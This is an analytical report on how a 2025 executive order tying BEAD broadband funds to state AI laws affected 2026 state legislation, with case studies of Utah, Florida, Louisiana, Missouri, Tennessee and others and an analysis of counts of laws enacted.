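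Suppose Wyoming has no AI law that Commerce would object to, and a new bill creates a 20 percent chance of being listed. California already has SB 53 and other likely targets, so suppose a new bill there raises the chance from 90 to 92 percent. Suppose also that either state, if listed, has an even chance of losing the money permanently and otherwise gets it three years late. At 4 percent annual interest, the delay reduces the money's value by about 11 percent.

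| | Wyoming | California, with its existing laws | California, if it had no AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | $174 million | $440 million | $440 million |
| Added chance of being listed | 20 percent | 2 percent | 20 percent |
| Expected loss | $19 million | $5 million | $49 million |
| Expected loss per resident | $33 | $0.12 | $1.24 |

The probabilities are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. Wyoming has far more money at stake per resident than California, which already has AI laws and so adds little to its expected loss by passing another. The threat should therefore work best on rural states that have not yet regulated AI.

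All these expected losses are smaller if legislators doubt that Commerce and NTIA will act. If they put the chance at one in four, Wyoming's expected loss falls to about $5 million. The delay in funding also gave states little reason to avoid AI laws in 2026, because NTIA was withholding non-deployment funds from every state.

The calculation leaves out politics. Bullock expected politicians in strongly Democratic states to have reason to fight the administration over popular AI laws, even if doing so cost their states some federal money. Politicians in Republican states might have reason to avoid the conflict.

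In June 2025, Heritage Foundation researchers Cochrane and Fitzhenry made a similar prediction about the Senate's proposed moratorium. They argued in *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* (2025) that small conservative states with tight budgets needed their BEAD money, while California and New York could give it up and keep enforcing their laws. California's award was less than 0.6 percent of its annual budget, and New York's was less than 0.3 percent. They also feared that the funding condition would discourage Utah, Florida and Tennessee from offering an alternative to California's approach.

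### Early reactions from state officials

California had the most laws to defend. On the day Trump signed the order, The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) listed several that federal agencies might challenge. One stops AI makers from blaming the technology itself when sued over harm, and another requires them to provide tools for identifying AI-generated images. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, according to PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site.

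Republican governors were divided. Utah's Spencer Cox said in February that regulation should be left to the states. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that he was willing to make allowances for companies developing models to compete with China, but not "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." Florida's Ron DeSantis campaigned for a state "AI Bill of Rights." In Louisiana, Governor Jeff Landry's office asked legislators to withdraw their bills.

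Attorneys general from both parties objected to the FCC's inquiry into state AI laws. On 3 March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states urged Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Their letter defended states' right to legislate and did not mention broadband money.

New Mexico's broadband office raised the threat in its official analyses of three bills. In January it analyzed HB 28, which would have required companies to tell consumers when they use AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The office found that the bill would not affect its own budget. But under "other substantive issues", *Agency Bill Analysis* (Brulotte, 2026) described the order and noted that the state expected at least $243 million for non-deployment projects. The office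 added similar warnings to its analyses of HB 141 and SB 68, and gave the sum as $293 million in the HB 141 analysis.

The warnings overstated one part of the order. Brulotte wrote that it "mandates" that states receiving discretionary grants not enforce identified AI laws, but section 5(b) only tells agencies to determine whether they may impose that condition. A legislator relying on the analysis would have overestimated how much money was at immediate risk.

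In June the office's director, Jeff Lopez, told a legislative committee that passing AI regulations could endanger the $293 million, 43 percent of the state's award. Davis (2026), in *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*, reported that Lopez's staff had reviewed New Mexico's existing laws and found none that could conflict with the order. A new law adds the most risk for a state with no conflicting laws. Tara Lujan, a Democratic representative, did not think the state should have to hold back but wanted the office to keep advising the committee. The risk to BEAD was still on the agenda when Lopez (2026) briefed another committee in August.

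### Six cases of federal pressure

| Proposal | Did anyone cite federal money? | White House involvement | Other opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Not in reported objections | Memo and talks with the sponsor | House speaker cited national security | Stalled in the House |
| Florida's AI Bill of Rights | Not in reported objections | Contact with the House speaker | Speaker wanted federal rules and was feuding with the Senate | Passed the Senate twice, no House vote |
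| Louisiana, seven bills | Yes | Two calls with the Senate president | Governor's office and a think tank | Sponsors shelved them |
| Missouri SB 1012 | Yes | Call with the sponsor | Business groups | Passed the Senate, rejected by a House committee |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Not in reported objections | Talks with legislators | None reported | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | Not in reported objections | Call to the sponsor | None reported | Narrowed to chatbots |

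### Utah's HB 286

HB 286 was a Republican bill that resembled California's SB 53. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google executive, wanted the largest AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents to the state's AI policy office. The bill also protected whistleblowers. According to PYMNTS, it capped penalties at $1 million and passed its House committee unanimously.

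In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo contains no legal argument, suggested amendment or mention of funding.

The pressure began before the memo. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, reported that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to advance the bill. A source said one official had told Fiefia that nothing he could do would satisfy them. KUER found that the bill had been stuck in the House since the beginning of February, so the talks may have mattered more than the memo.

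Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood some of the administration's concerns, because the bill would put matters touching on national security into state law. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that the House instead advanced Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. That bill would require the chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a person.

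The failure of HB 286 is strong evidence that the White House can stop a bill in a Republican state, but only weak evidence that the funding threat can. It also shows that the order's child safety exemption gives little protection. The White House rejected the bill outright even though it required child-protection plans and Fiefia promoted it as a child safety measure.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

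DeSantis' bill, SB 482, would have required parental consent before companion chatbots could talk to minors, with fines of up to $50,000. In February the White House contacted Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, to object to it. The Senate passed the bill on 4 March with only two votes against (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*). Perez did not bring it to a vote, and LegiScan's *FL S0482* (2026) records that it died on 13 March.

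DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. The Senate passed a refiled version 37–1 (Costeines 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez again refused to take it up, this time because nobody had filed a bill before the session started (Mitchell 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

Perez did cite the order, but as a statement of who should regulate AI. He said that neither the order nor the proposed federal legislation invites "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence" (Caputo 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). He had other reasons to block the bill. The House and Senate were feuding so badly that they had made little progress on the state budget, and the House opposed most of DeSantis' ideas. The AI industry was also spending money in Florida politics, and a leading pro-AI political group gave $5 million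 to Byron Donalds, the favorite to succeed DeSantis.

Florida did pass a data center law, SB 484, but it was weaker than DeSantis wanted. Kiowa County Press reports that it lets companies keep their plans for new data centers confidential for a year and that the House was unwilling to go further. The administration had objected to this bill too, although the order also exempts data center infrastructure.

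### Louisiana and Missouri

The clearest evidence that the funding threat had an effect comes from Louisiana. At the end of March, six legislators confirmed that they were shelving seven AI bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). The bills covered health insurance decisions, medical treatment, employment and chatbots that interact with children.

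Two sponsors gave the possible loss of federal funding as the reason. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, feared that his insurance bill "could jeopardize some funding". Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, said that Landry's office had asked him to withdraw two bills. Cox liked one of them but said that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money."

State officials and policy advocates say Louisiana could lose roughly $800 million, or about $170 per resident. The Center Square (2026) calls this the state's total BEAD allocation, but it is probably only the leftover part, because NTIA allocated Louisiana about $1.36 billion in 2023. Landry already had plans for the leftover money, which gave him a strong reason to protect it.

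The order alone had not stopped legislators from writing the bills. They began filing them in February, two months after Trump signed the order, and Cox said they heard "grumblings" only after that. The threat began to have an effect when state officials repeated it. The conservative Pelican Institute, which works closely with Landry, also publicly urged legislators to back off. Meanwhile the House and Senate unanimously passed bills on AI-generated sexual images of children, a subject the White House had said in March that states could regulate.

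In Missouri, Republican senators used the threat against a colleague from their own party, Joe Nicola. His SB 1012 would have always held a person or company legally responsible for harm caused by AI. During a debate in March, Senator Jamie Burger read the whole order aloud and asked for Nicola's response. Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

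About $900 million was at stake, more than half of Missouri's award. Nicola considered the money the main obstacle to the bill. Representative Louis Riggs, who sponsored a resolution to keep the funds in the state, said that restricting AI would "literally cost us $900 million". Riggs treated the loss as certain, although Commerce had listed no laws and NTIA had no penalty to apply. If other legislators did the same, the threat may have deterred them far more than the risk justified.

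Nicola then called the White House. By his account, an official told him the bill was too broad and some of its penalties too steep (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). By 10 April he was on his eleventh draft. The Salem News reported that he was rewriting the section on developers' liability in response to the White House but had kept the provision making it a felony to share deepfakes.

The Senate passed the revised bill on 6 May. Six days later, a House committee rejected it, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee's vote was unanimous. Opponents complained about the bill's breadth and drafting errors, not broadband money, according to the Columbia Missourian. In written testimony, the technology trade association NetChoice warned of an "untenable regulatory and liability regime" (Bos, 2026, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience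 and Responsibility Act*).

The funding threat delayed and probably weakened SB 1012, but the Senate still passed it. Consulting the White House may have reassured rural senators that the revised bill was less likely to cost them money. Business opposition better explains what happened in the House than the funding threat does.

### States that went ahead

Nebraska and Tennessee considered Republican bills that resembled the California and New York laws. After talks with the White House, legislators in both states narrowed the bills to cover only chatbots, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tennessee's sponsor, Ken Yager, said on 7 April that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning.

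But Tennessee also enacted one of the strictest AI laws in the country. SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, among other things, and lets people sue for $150,000. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) calls this the most aggressive line any legislature has drawn. Engine represents startups and opposes the law, so its summary may emphasize the harshest reading. Still, a state anxious to avoid any risk of being listed would not have passed a law that punishes AI development directly.

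Democratic states were more openly dismissive. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told Levy, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." In 2026, California enacted several laws on chatbots and digital replicas of people, according to Jones.

But California has yielded to a threat to its broadband funding before. When Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner dropped her 2025 bill on broadband prices, she said that NTIA's new rules had "put at risk $1.86 billion in broadband infrastructure funding", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. That was the state's entire award, more than four times what section 5(a) endangers. Even a wealthy state may respond to a threat if the sum is large enough.

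### How many laws states passed

The best count is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), which compares the first half of 2026 with the same period in 2025. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, published it in Tech Policy Press.

| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 | Down 10 percent |
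| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 28 | Up 4 percent |
| States that enacted an AI law | 39 | 29 | Down 26 percent |
| AI laws per state that enacted any | 3.1 | 3.8 | Up 21 percent |

Fewer states passed AI laws than in 2025, but those that did passed more of them. Of the 21 states that had not passed one, ten were still in session on 1 July. Even if all ten had done so by the end of the year, the number of states with new AI laws would have reached 39, compared with 46 in 2025.

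Counts by different organizations can't be compared. For 2025, Brennen counted 159 AI laws, while The Markup cited an advocacy group's total of just over 70. The conservative Institute for Family Studies (2026) cited a count of 136, of which only 26 regulated AI companies directly. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 14 measures from 13 states by mid-March 2026. That low number is weak evidence that the order had an effect, because many legislatures pass most of their bills near the end of a session.

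Legislators kept introducing AI bills despite the threat. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy in June that they had introduced more than in 2025, including some from Republicans. Jones reports that nearly every state with a 2026 session considered AI bills. The trade association behind Jones's report wants a national standard, so it has a reason to emphasize growth, but Gluck's assessment is consistent with the report.

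The types of AI laws states passed changed more than the number. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic ones. In 2025, only California and New York had passed such laws. Support for broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed, and Colorado scaled back its own. Apart from Illinois's bill, the only measure on frontier AI Brennen found was a Connecticut law protecting whistleblowers. Pluribus News, which covers state politics, concluded that Trump had probably changed the types of bills that passed but had done little to limit their number.

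### Other reasons for the slowdown

Legislative calendars explain much of the fall in the number of states. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and Arkansas meets mainly to pass a budget. Texas, Montana and Arkansas were among the five states that passed the most AI laws in 2025, so the calendar probably accounts for at least three of the ten missing states, and perhaps five. New Mexico's legislature met for only 30 days, mostly on budget and tax matters (University of New Mexico, 2026).

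Legislative calendars also affect the apparent gap between the parties. Brennen found that 61 percent of states under full Republican control (14 of 23) had passed an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. Without Texas, Montana and North Dakota, the Republican share rises to 70 percent (14 of 20), almost the same as the Democratic share. If the order had deterred conservative states in general, the Republican share should be visibly lower.

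Brennen also compared states' BEAD allocations. States that had passed AI laws averaged $742 million, and those that had not averaged $921 million. Two very large states account for this difference, which could otherwise suggest deterrence. California had not passed a law by July but was widely expected to. Counting it among the states with new laws changes the averages to about $780 million for that group and $874 million for the others (the article swaps these two figures). Removing Texas, which received $3.3 billion and whose legislature did not meet, lowers the second average to about $745 million, which eliminates the gap.

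This is still a crude test because it uses allocations instead of leftover funds and ignores population. A better test would compare leftover money per resident in states that considered similar bills. It would also have to account for bills that legislators never introduced.

The shift toward narrower laws began before the order. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) called 2025 a "year of narrowing priorities". Congress had debated the moratorium that summer, so federal pressure may have played a part, but governors were also blocking broad bills for their own reasons. According to IAPP, legislators were concentrating on chatbots, health care and pricing by early 2026. Lawsuits had also made chatbots an obvious subject. The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI, inspired Fiefia's HB 286.

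The order probably reinforced this trend. Brennen suggests that its exemptions for child safety and data centers made legislators feel safer working on those subjects, which reduced any broader deterrent effect. The exemptions apply only to the White House's proposal to Congress, but they gave states the best available clue about which laws the administration would tolerate.

The prospect of a federal law gave some legislators another reason to wait. Perez wanted Congress to regulate AI, and Burger argued that Missouri could not control a technology that crosses state lines. The White House's March framework made waiting easier to defend. But Nicola and others thought states should legislate because Congress had failed to act.

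### Whose forecasts held up

Events in Louisiana and the debate in Missouri support Bullock's view that the prospect of losing grants could make some states abandon AI bills, although the Missouri Senate eventually passed its bill. Nationally, though, White House calls and memos changed more of the prominent bills than the threat to broadband money did. Axios described those calls as a substitute for an actual federal policy.

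Lawyers such as McGrail doubted that the BEAD statute allows an AI condition, but a legally weak threat can still influence legislators who don't want to wait years for a ruling. The bills in Louisiana died without any agency having to defend its authority.

People who dismissed the threat altogether were right that no penalty would come soon. Nicola correctly told his colleagues that Texas had passed AI laws without losing money, but they stalled his bill.

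Supporters of the administration mostly defended its goal. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) praised Perez for protecting innovation. The Pelican Institute's Erin Bendily argued that a patchwork of state laws would raise costs and help China. Few commentators defended using broadband money to achieve that goal. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota came closest during the 2025 moratorium debate, when he told Axios (2025) that a state could keep its funds if "you simply don't try to regulate AI development".

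Other conservatives shared the goal but disliked the method. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025), Kristian Stout welcomed a pause on state AI laws but called tying it to money already allocated a bad precedent. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a commentary on Utah, rejected both the goal and the method and defended HB 286 as a measured bill. A source involved in the Tennessee legislation told Mitchell that the White House had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" over its national framework by intervening in Tennessee and Missouri, the home states of Senators Blackburn and Josh Hawley, whose support it needed.

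Cochrane and Fitzhenry's forecast was accurate about California and New York, which kept their laws and passed more, but only partly right about poorer conservative states. Louisiana yielded, Missouri hesitated, and Tennessee narrowed one bill but enacted another that was much harsher. Cochrane and Fitzhenry also did not predict that New Mexico, a Democratic state with a large rural population, would start checking its AI bills against the order.

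Their most accurate warning was that the Senate's plan would leave California and New York to set AI rules for the rest of the country while discouraging conservative states from offering alternatives. The order and the White House's calls had much the same effect on frontier reporting laws. Utah's bill stalled, and Nebraska and Tennessee narrowed theirs to cover only chatbots. The three states that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks are California, New York and Illinois.
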